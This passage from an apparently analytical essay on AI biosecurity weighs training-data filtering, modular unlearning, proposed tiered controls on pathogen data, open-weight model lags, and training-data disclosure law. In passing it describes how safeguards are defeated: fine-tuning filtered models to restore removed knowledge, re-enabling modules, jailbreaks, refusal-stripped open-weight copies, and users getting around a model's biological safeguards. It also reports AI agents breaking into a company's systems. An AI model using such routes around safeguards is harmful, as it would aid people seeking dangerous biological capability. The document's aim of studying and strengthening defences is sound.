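The fine-tuning result is less impressive than it seems because the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. Roland and colleagues always used about half a million tokens per subject. This was more than a fifth of the text about the subject that an ordinary model of the smallest size had trained on, but only about 0.2% for the largest size, which had trained on far more text. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text to attack their filtered models, and Roland and colleagues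 expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge.

They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology. They attribute this to a change in how the software combined updates from different batches. The change fixed a weakness that they had offset at smaller sizes by showing GRAM extra text on the restricted subjects, but they kept showing it the extra text at 5 billion parameters. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same change hardly affected the removed subjects, so the finding about removal probably still holds.

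All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what it can help someone do. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when restricted and useful abilities overlap heavily, as they often do in biology.

### What an open release could include

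Both plans work best for a developer that keeps the model's weights private. The developer decides which version or module each user gets, so a member of the public who jailbreaks the general model can't reach the specialist knowledge. If a vetted user misuses that knowledge, the developer can cut off their access.

None of this works if the developer publishes the complete model. Anyone who downloads a GRAM model with its modules can change m from 0 to 1. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back up restored the model's knowledge of that subject to roughly the level of an ordinary model. Switching a module off before release would therefore provide no protection if the module was still in the file.

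The developer would have to delete the restricted modules, as Roland and colleagues suggest, but could then publish the core and the modules for harmless subjects. Under O'Brien's plan, it could publish the general version. In either case, it could also release its filtering code and test results. It would have to withhold the removed documents, the specialist version, and any add-on that would turn the general version into the specialist one.

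A leaked module would do more damage if the core was already public. Each module in the 5-billion-parameter model has about 350 million parameters, or 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone who obtained that file could attach it to the public core without any training. The developer could prevent this by training a separate core for the public, since a module is unlikely to work with a core it was not trained with. However, the developer would have to pay for another full training run.

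Deleting the modules would leave a core that still knows plenty of general science. By Roland and colleagues' results, this core would behave much like a filtered model, so anyone with enough suitable text could fine-tune it to restore what the developer had removed. Their suggestion that deletion would allow open releases with "purely beneficial capabilities" is therefore too optimistic.

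## Can data that is not yet public still be controlled?

An attacker needs suitable data to restore knowledge that a developer has filtered out of an open-weight model. Teaching a filtered protein model about viruses cost under $80 because anyone could download the viral proteins. If those proteins had never been public, an attacker would have had to steal the data or repeat the experiments that produced them.

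Nobody can take back data that is already in a public archive. But laboratories keep producing new measurements, institutions hold unreleased datasets, and experienced scientists have practical skills that they never wrote down. One detailed plan proposes controls on new data about viruses.

### Five levels of pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes a system of Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, that would restrict a dataset more tightly the more it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each level would cover and suggests safeguards, with each level adding to those of the one below.

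| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | People with a managed account | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Which hosts viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics can infect, and how they persist or avoid detection | People with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks in the data |
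| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or medicines | People with approval for a particular use | A secure computing environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | People who pass screening in advance | Facial recognition, monitoring across institutions |

The top levels mostly cover functional data, which records what happens when some of the letters in a virus's genome change. A genetic sequence gives only the order of those letters. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins researcher who worked on both papers, says in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that sequencing has become extremely cheap, but producing functional data still takes a laboratory and expert staff. That makes functional data a better place to apply controls.

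Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most. Nobody has counted, and outsiders can see little of what private laboratories do. The 99% figure could also be misleading, because public archives hold petabytes of DNA from every kind of organism. Nearly all biological data could stay open even if most new data in virology were restricted.

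#### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write classification rules based on facts such as the virus family, the property an experiment measures and the amount of data. Earlier American policies relied heavily on scientists' own judgement of whether they could "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result.

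The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to people with government grants.

The plan leaves published data alone. Pannu says that scrubbing it from the internet would take an enormous effort and probably wouldn't be worth it. Copies are already widespread. War on the Rocks reports that China regularly imports data from American public repositories. But leaving published data alone makes BDL-1 a little odd, because a researcher would need an account to download a new viral sequence and could still download millions of old ones anonymously. The plan could achieve more at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where much of the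 data doesn't exist yet.

### How much depends on this data

The main evidence for the plan comes from ESM3 and Evo 2, the two biology models whose developers left viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale trained another version of ESM3 with the viral proteins included, and that version did noticeably better on tests about viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

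However, both developers withheld the kind of sequence and protein data that belongs in BDL-1, and much of it is public. The stricter levels rest on the assumption that adding functional data makes a model much more dangerous, but none of the experiments tested this. The Evo 2 result is slight evidence against that assumption, since the model got better at predicting immune escape, a BDL-3 property, from sequences alone.

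Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict, without any functional data, how well viruses will function. They say they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences. They call their plan a set of hypotheses and ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets.

A report by the US National Academies on AI in the life sciences gives the assumption some indirect support. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about that report, the Academies found that models could not reliably predict how easily a virus spreads or design a new one, largely because suitable training data didn't exist. Archives held millions of viral sequences, but few came with measurements of what the virus does. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 structures that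 biologists had worked out over decades.

AlphaFold is a good example of what one excellent dataset can make possible. A dataset about transmission might not work as well, because whether a virus spreads depends on whole bodies and populations, which are much more complicated than a single protein.

### Delay during an outbreak

Controls on data could lead to more deaths if they slowed the response to a new disease. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blogger considers how the levels would have worked in early 2020. A researcher in China published the first genome on 10 January and, Pannu says, did not ask the government's permission. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech chose vaccine candidates using such data before the World Health Organization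 declared a pandemic in March.

The genome would probably have been BDL-1, so anyone with an account could have downloaded it. The measurements would probably have been BDL-3 or BDL-4, and scientists would have needed approval to use them.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that governments should lift the restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. The blogger replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most, because a committee would have to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The United States declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, three weeks after the SARS-CoV-2 genome was published. An exception that depended on such a declaration would have left the genome restricted during those weeks.

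An exception for the new virus might also be too narrow. Pannu points out that vaccine designers knew which protein to target from years of research on the original SARS virus. If that research had produced BDL-3 data, lifting restrictions on COVID-19 data alone would not have released it.

However, scientists who already had approval could have kept working, so the delay would mostly have affected newcomers to the field. Pannu adds that clinical trials, regulation, manufacturing and distribution took much longer than designing the vaccine. A few days' wait for data would still have mattered because the virus was spreading so fast, but it would have been a small part of the total time. The blogger likes the plan overall and wants an exception that takes effect without committee deliberation.

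### The National Academies' alternative

The National Academies oppose broad restrictions. Their report treats biological databases as national assets and recommends spending more on them, keeping good records of where data came from, and watching for new datasets that could give models dangerous abilities, such as one linking many viral sequences to how easily each virus spreads. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), an earlier post about the report, contrasts this approach with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

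Bloomfield and colleagues also want most data to stay open, so the two sides disagree mainly about when to act. If the warning sign is a dataset that someone has already published, it comes too late to withdraw the data. Monitoring can prevent this only if somebody looks at the data before publication, and that is fairly close to the BDL plan, in which scientists classify their data before collecting it.

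The Academies' approach doesn't burden scientists until there is a specific reason to, which is an important advantage while the evidence for the upper levels is so thin. But it makes sense to be more cautious about publishing a dangerous dataset than about imposing an unnecessary restriction, because a government can lift the restriction later and nobody can undo the publication.

### What human genetic data can teach

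Many scientists already work under similar controls. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) generally requires the researchers it funds to protect individual people's genetic data. Anyone who wants to use the data must apply to a committee of NIH staff.

This shows that controlled access is workable, but it has frustrated scientists. Committees can take months to answer. Some scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary, obscure, or meant to block research the committee dislikes, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their deadlines and appeals with these complaints in mind.

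Britain's OpenSAFELY is a better model in some ways. It lets researchers study the health records of about 95% of the British population without seeing any individual's record. They send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY started in 2020, during the pandemic, which suggests that a secure system can be set up quickly in a crisis if there is enough support.

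However, OpenSAFELY mostly runs statistical studies. Training an AI model on protected data takes far more computing power, and the finished model is itself a security risk because it may reproduce the data or have learned the dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A secure system with enough specialised chips would be expensive, so they want Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories could use for a fee.

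#### The cost to open science

Even a fast, well-funded system would conflict with how universities reward researchers. The University of Virginia blogger, who sits on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most would still give little credit for a tool only approved users can reach. The blogger is discussing AI tools, but a scientist who produced a restricted dataset could have the same problem.

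A compulsory rule would help a little, since nobody could get ahead of competitors by publishing the same kind of data openly. Pannu argues that a single secure platform would also be more useful for AI research than datasets scattered among laboratories. If attackers could not get the data for fine-tuning, developers would have less reason to keep their models closed. Academic biology relies heavily on open models, so restricting the data might leave many biologists who never work with dangerous viruses better off overall.

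Scientists may also work around controls that they find too strict. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some people had got around its models' biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not allege that they meant harm.

### Leaks and repeated experiments

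A restricted dataset can leak, and functional data can be dangerous in very small amounts. Suppose a laboratory measures the effect of every possible single substitution in a protein of 200 amino acids. Each position has 19 alternatives, so the dataset has 200 × 19 = 3,800 results and would fit in an email attachment. A limit on downloads would do little to protect a file that small.

In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the consumer DNA-testing company 23andMe using passwords that customers had reused on other sites. They then used a feature for finding relatives to get information about 6.9 million people. The breach shows how much an attacker can get from relatively few ordinary logins, though it isn't evidence that controlled research archives fail, because 23andMe wasn't running one. The physical security keys required from BDL-2 upwards would stop this particular attack.

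A leak of pathogen data could also be harder to contain than a leak of genetic records. If thieves copy 1% of a medical database, the other 99% of patients keep their privacy, but once someone publishes one small table about a virus, anyone can train a model on it.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest ways to trace leaks. A data provider could hide an identifier in a genetic sequence by swapping parts of it for equivalents that encode the same protein. It could also plant decoys, such as a protein that could never fold properly, and treat any attempt to use one as a sign of misuse. These methods are immature. Editing a sequence can destroy the identifier, and a decoy might mislead an honest scientist. The methods can also only help catch whoever is responsible after the data has leaked. Keeping BDL-3 and BDL-4 data inside a secure environment protects it better because approved users never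 have a copy to lose.

Even if one laboratory keeps its results secret, another could also produce the same data by repeating the experiment, perhaps in a country without the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar. Pannu is optimistic about this, because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a government that can't easily protect its own people from it.

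Having to repeat the experiments would seriously hinder the lone attackers and small groups that worry Pannu most, because they would need a laboratory and much of the expertise they hoped to get from a model. Repeating the experiments could become easier as automated laboratories improve, and the cost of sequencing has already fallen faster than the cost of computing. Still, anyone can currently download the data anonymously by default, so even modest controls would make an attack harder.

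### What governments and funders have done so far

The levels have attracted support but little official action. After the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports this as support for the framework, but the workshop paper mentions only data controls in general. Pannu told Axios that developers still have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some guess and voluntarily exclude virus data.

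As of mid-November 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed no U.S. rule that restricts pathogen data by level. The government has mainly acted on experiments and materials rather than data.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The ban overlaps with BDL-4, since a laboratory that can't do the experiment can't produce the data. In that respect it goes further than the levels, which would let approved scientists use such data. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country or organisation on a government list is involved, so an American group can still train a model on whatever pathogen data it has. The policy suggests that journals consider extra review for some risky papers but doesn't require it, and it largely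 excludes privately funded research.

Microbiologists have objected to this ban for the same reason that critics object to data controls. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines the banned research too broadly and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy allows a faster review for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply it.

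In November 2026 the White House also announced that federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the order. These checks could still stop an attacker who already has the data and a capable model, because turning a design into a virus requires physical DNA.

Congress has paid more attention to making biological data useful for AI. One Senate bill would have a federal agency set standards for preparing datasets for AI models. Another would give researchers a single entry point to high-quality biological data while keeping existing privacy protections (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). A third would strengthen cyber defences for biotechnology and sensitive genetic data (Starks, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*, 2026). These bills could eventually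 provide some of the systems that data levels would need. Without the levels, though, a single entry point could make it easier to gather risky data.

Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, calls federal biological data "ungoverned" and proposes replacing each agency's separate agreements with one tiered system. Controlling new data is becoming more urgent because governments and philanthropists plan to fund huge datasets. Pannu mentions the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on scientific data, and a commitment of billions of dollars from the OpenAI Foundation. If the funders set access rules before the experiments start, they can still control all of the results.

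### Skills that nobody wrote down

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced scientist may notice that cells look unhealthy without being able to explain how. The corpus never contained this knowledge, so a developer can't filter it out. For a long time, its absence was a comforting reason to think that a chatbot could not replace laboratory training. Pannu says that making a dangerous virus from scratch still takes a lot of expertise.

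Models now seem to be better at laboratory troubleshooting than one might expect. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has said that leading models can diagnose problems with an experiment from a phone photograph better than people with PhDs do on average. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) also report in *Biosecurity Strategy* that models can outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

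These tests measure advice, which a novice still has to carry out. Someone who has never grown cells may photograph the wrong thing, or not notice a problem until the experiment is ruined. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 had a similar limit, because it scored written plans that nobody tried to follow in a laboratory. A high score therefore shows that a model can do part of a supervisor's job, but not that a novice with a model could finish months of difficult work.

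Tacit knowledge may also be turning into data. A scientist who asks a chatbot why an experiment failed often describes details that would never appear in a paper, adds a photograph, and later mentions what fixed the problem. Some companies train on their users' conversations, so they could gradually build a record of practical skill that no public archive has. Outsiders couldn't copy that record, but each company would have to decide whether to train its next model on it.

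## Does filtering help if other developers do not filter, and can anyone check?

Filtering by one developer helps less if others don't filter, because an attacker can choose between models. If five companies release equally capable open-weight models and four of them filter out dangerous biology, the attacker can download the fifth. The fifth company only had to train on a public corpus without filtering it. It can't recall the downloaded copies if it later regrets the release.

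Refusals have the same problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, asked a range of models dangerous biology questions. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of them, the least cautious refused under 10%, and no open-weight model refused even half. SecureBio concludes that the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable, permissive alternative. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* adds that people already share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed.

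SecureBio's conclusion is too strong for some attackers. Stopping someone who asks whichever chatbot is already on their phone is still worthwhile, and the largest open-weight models are harder to use because they need expensive hardware or a rented server. But anyone patient enough to plan a biological attack would probably compare models first. The hardware obstacle is also temporary. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier AI's performance within a year.

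### What a few months are worth

Suppose a developer releases a filtered open-weight model today, and a competitor releases an equally capable unfiltered one in four months. The filter has bought four months in which nobody could download a model with both that level of ability and the dangerous knowledge. It may buy less, because somebody could restore the knowledge to the filtered model sooner and publish the result:

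delay = whichever is shorter: the time until an equally capable unfiltered model appears, or the time until someone restores the filtered one and shares it

If restoring it takes a skilled group three weeks, the filter buys three weeks.

The delay also depends on who else filters. Imagine that developer A can release a model of a certain ability now, B in two months, C in five and D in twelve. Assuming that nobody restores the knowledge, the results are:

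| Who filters | First unfiltered model of that ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A's, now | None |
| A | B's | 2 months |
| A and B | C's | 5 months |
| A, B and C | D's | 12 months |
| A, C and D | B's | 2 months |

In the last row, B refuses to filter, which makes the filters at C and D useless for this purpose. Each developer therefore has little reason to filter unless it expects its closest rivals to do the same. The computing costs little, but a filter that makes a model worse at virology could lose customers to a company that doesn't filter. Controls on unpublished data, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, would avoid this problem by keeping the data from all developers.

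#### How long the lag is now

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on the index used for this estimate, which combines many tests, is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimates in 2024 ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

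The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Results Amazon (2026) published with its open-weight model Ergo show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, ahead of every closed model in the comparison. On Amazon's unpublished coding tasks, it scored 58.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. Developers can tune a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so public scores probably overstate how capable some open-weight models are.

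Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are slightly longer than four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The lag in dangerous biology could also be different.

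These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they roughly indicate how long a closed developer's safeguards can delay access to similar capabilities. Other open-weight models can be much closer behind a filtered open-weight model. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 four months later, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 eight weeks after that. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. If a developer had filtered any one of these models, an attacker could have used another of similar ability almost immediately.

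#### When delay has value

A delay is most useful when somebody has a plan for the time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can often use a few months well, and one that expects attackers to have such a model by spring can shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

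Biological defences take longer to build. US agencies got about six months just to explain how they would apply July's policy on high-risk life sciences research. Four months would help a government finish a defence already under way, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders, but would be far too short to build one from scratch.

Even if nobody prepares, a delay shortens the period of danger a little. If unfiltered models of a given ability created a 1% chance of disaster each year, a four-month delay would avoid about a third of a percentage point of risk. Delaying every generation of models by four months would keep attackers four months behind the frontier, but the delays wouldn't add up to a longer lead.

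Delay can also hurt defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The dispute matters more for cybersecurity than for biology, because Hugging Face could have defended itself just as well with a model that lacked virology knowledge.

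### What open-weight developers say they remove

Of the large developers, OpenAI makes the most specific claim, that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss.

Google is vaguer about what it filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for its largest Gemma 4 model, lists a filter for child sexual abuse material, another for personal information and other sensitive data, and additional filtering "based on content quality and safety in line with our policies". Those policies are meant, among other things, to stop the model from generating instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so the additional filtering may well catch some text about weapons. But Google does not mention biology or chemistry when describing the filters.

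In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta described removing websites it had ranked as harmful under its safety standards, along with sites known for adult content or likely to contain a lot of personal information. A filter that judges whole sites would miss most dangerous biology, since much of it comes from respectable journals. Mistral's 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, doesn't describe the training data.

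Amazon's announcement of Ergo on 1 December 2026 focused on coding, speed and price. Amazon has also given only general information about its closed Nova models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says it trained them on licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes testing one Nova model for weapons-related abilities with outside experts, and mentions filtering the outputs of its services. That filtering would not cover a downloaded model such as Ergo.

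Chinese developers describe filters with other aims. DeepSeek says in its 2024 paper on V2 that it removed "contentious content" to reduce bias from particular regional cultures. Alibaba says in its 2025 report on Qwen3 that it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety. The report doesn't explain what counted as unsafe or how much unsafe text Alibaba removed.

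A developer that says nothing about filtering may still do it. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy and a good safety reason to keep their filter's word list private, because an attacker could use it to learn what to look for. The safety reason doesn't apply to the total amount of data removed, or to test scores for models trained with and without the filter, both of which O'Brien and colleagues published.

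### Records of where data came from

Provenance is the record of where training data came from and what a developer did to it. A good record would show an outsider whether the developer used a particular source and which filters it applied. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Goldman that she was tired of hearing, especially from OpenAI, that the data was too vast for anyone to know what was in it.

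A German consortium has since documented a corpus on the commercial scale. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the roughly 27 trillion tokens used to train the consortium's model, Soofi S. For every source, it gives the number of tokens, how many times the model was trained on them, and the source's share of the mixture. It also lists datasets that the consortium considered and left out. For commercially licensed text, it gives only aggregate statistics, because the licences don't let the consortium release the text.

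Such a record still mostly describes datasets rather than individual documents, so a reader can learn that a model trained on a certain web corpus, but not how many pages of that corpus explain something dangerous. Rephrased and machine-written text makes the record less informative, because a fact in that text can come from a page the record doesn't name. A developer can also leave out a source, by mistake or on purpose.

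#### Disclosure across 41 releases

Most open-weight developers publish far less than this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) compared the documentation for 41 releases from 17 model families. It took 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose, and applied them only to pretraining. ChatGPT provisionally scored each release, and both researchers then checked every score.

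Two of the criteria bear directly on whether outsiders can check a corpus:

- *External data access*: the developer names at least one financially independent organisation that has direct access to the training data. A developer may also earn the point by justifying why it withholds narrow parts of the data.
- *Data replicability*: the developer lists all the publicly available training data, and all the data that others can obtain from third parties, and says where to get it.

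None of the 41 releases met the access criterion. Even OLMo, whose corpus anyone can download, did not meet it, because the criterion requires a named organisation. Fourteen releases met the replicability criterion, all from projects that Islam and Zaman had classed as open source or reproducible, such as OLMo. None of the 27 releases they classed as merely open-weight met it.

The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 of the 24 criteria on average, and the 14 reproducible ones met 16.1. That difference is partly built in, because access to data and code helped to decide which group a release belonged to. The changes within each family are more informative:

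| Family | Scores of successive releases, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (Ai2) | 15, 17, 17 |

The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive releases across ten model families, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named seven data sources for the first Llama and gave their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl and 2.5% from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. It disclosed only "a new mix" of public sources for Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, it described its processing better but gave only broad categories of content, such as general knowledge and code.

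A score of zero means that the documents didn't meet the full requirement, though the developer may still have disclosed something useful. The 41 releases were weighted towards developers that publish technical reports, so the industry as a whole is probably less open. None of the 24 criteria covers dangerous knowledge. The closest ones concern what processing a developer did, why, and how. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 14 earned the point for explaining the purpose of each step, and only six earned the point for explaining how the developer carried it out.

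### Checking a claim about training data

The simplest way to support a claim about training data is to publish the corpus and the filtering code, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so that anyone can search for a passage or rerun the filter. Publishing them does not prove that the developer trained the model on exactly that corpus.

Outsiders can also use OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, to compare an OLMo model's answer with the model's training text. The tool highlights long passages that match word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer, and the tool would miss a paraphrase. When the corpus is secret, researchers can sometimes prompt a model to reproduce part of its training data. If the model reproduces a page of unusual text exactly, it was very probably trained on that page.

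A developer that wants to keep its corpus private could offer a proof of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, which commits the developer to one version of the data. An auditor later repeats some stretches of the training on the declared data and checks that each ends at nearly the same weights as the saved copy. The match can't be exact because chips round their arithmetic slightly differently. The auditor has to see the data, so the developer must trust the auditor to keep it secret.

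Suppose an auditor divides a training run into 100 stretches and repeats five at random. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, that would take about 105,000 chip-hours and cost $310,000 at the rental price used earlier. If the developer had secretly added text to 20 of the stretches, the auditor would have a 68% chance of repeating at least one of them, but only a 5% chance if the developer had added text to a single stretch. Even if the auditor repeated an altered stretch, a few extra documents might change the weights too little to stand out from the rounding differences.

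#### Why absence is harder to show

Someone can prove that a corpus contains dangerous text by finding one example, but proving that it contains none would require checking every document and recognising dangerous text even when it has been translated or paraphrased.

Checking a sample leaves a lot of room for error. If a share *p* of the documents is dangerous, the chance that *n* documents picked at random include none of them is:

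(1 − p)ⁿ

If a share *p* of the corpus is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains no dangerous ones falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the corpus is dangerous. In a corpus of 500 million documents, that could still be 150,000 dangerous ones. Gaber and colleagues' small models did most of their learning about an invented fact within about 300 exposures, so a clean sample of this size would provide very little reassurance.

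Islam and Zaman mention a "data portrait" as a way to inspect a corpus. It is a compact index that lets outsiders check whether the corpus contains an exact string of text without seeing the rest. The usual design sometimes reports a passage that isn't there but never misses one that is, so a negative result rules that passage out. The corpus could still contain the same information in other words, and outsiders have to trust the developer who built the index.

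For safety, it matters more whether the model has the knowledge than whether the corpus had the text. Anyone with an open-weight model can test this by asking it questions and then fine-tuning it to see how quickly it relearns the subject, as in the unlearning experiments. An outside laboratory can therefore check that a model lacks knowledge of virology without the developer's help, but would need a lot of help to check that the developer removed all the dangerous virology from the corpus.

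### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all regulate training data. The EU and California mainly require disclosure, and China also requires companies to screen the data.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets, the web domains that contributed most text, the approximate amount of data, and the measures taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Published virology papers are not illegal, so a developer can complete the template without revealing whether it filtered dangerous biology.

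The early summaries are also imprecise. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades them, and its *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's summary 60% for transparency and 54% for usefulness, both a C. In the template's section on large public datasets, Google wrote that its datasets cover sectors such as education, government and research. AIAL gave that section 7% for transparency. The size bands are also very wide. For images, Google could choose between fewer than a million, a million to a billion, and more than a billion. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* reports finding no public summary for that model.

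Developers must also keep more detailed technical documents, including how they selected and filtered the data, and show them to the EU's AI Office if it asks. But the Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this requirement unless they pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates for eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 range from 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, around half the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk.

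Companies that sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from models above the threshold, and to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The code lists filtering the training data as one way to do this, but developers can choose other methods. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act.

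Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

#### California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers free and paid generative AI systems offered to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, its rough size, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

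They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. An honest answer should mention any filter for weapons knowledge, but a phrase as general as Google's "quality and safety" might be enough. The law doesn't require filtering and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

#### China

China's standards come closest to requiring data filtering. Its cybersecurity standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI in February 2024. Under these, a company should sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It should then screen the collected text with keywords, classifiers and human checks. Finally, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must pass. National standards on generative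 AI services and on the security of their training data followed in November 2025.

The requirements list 31 risks, most of them about politics, discrimination, business misconduct and individual rights. The list includes terrorism but not ordinary science that could help someone make a weapon, unless another law already prohibits it. A separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, but it is guidance and sets no test.

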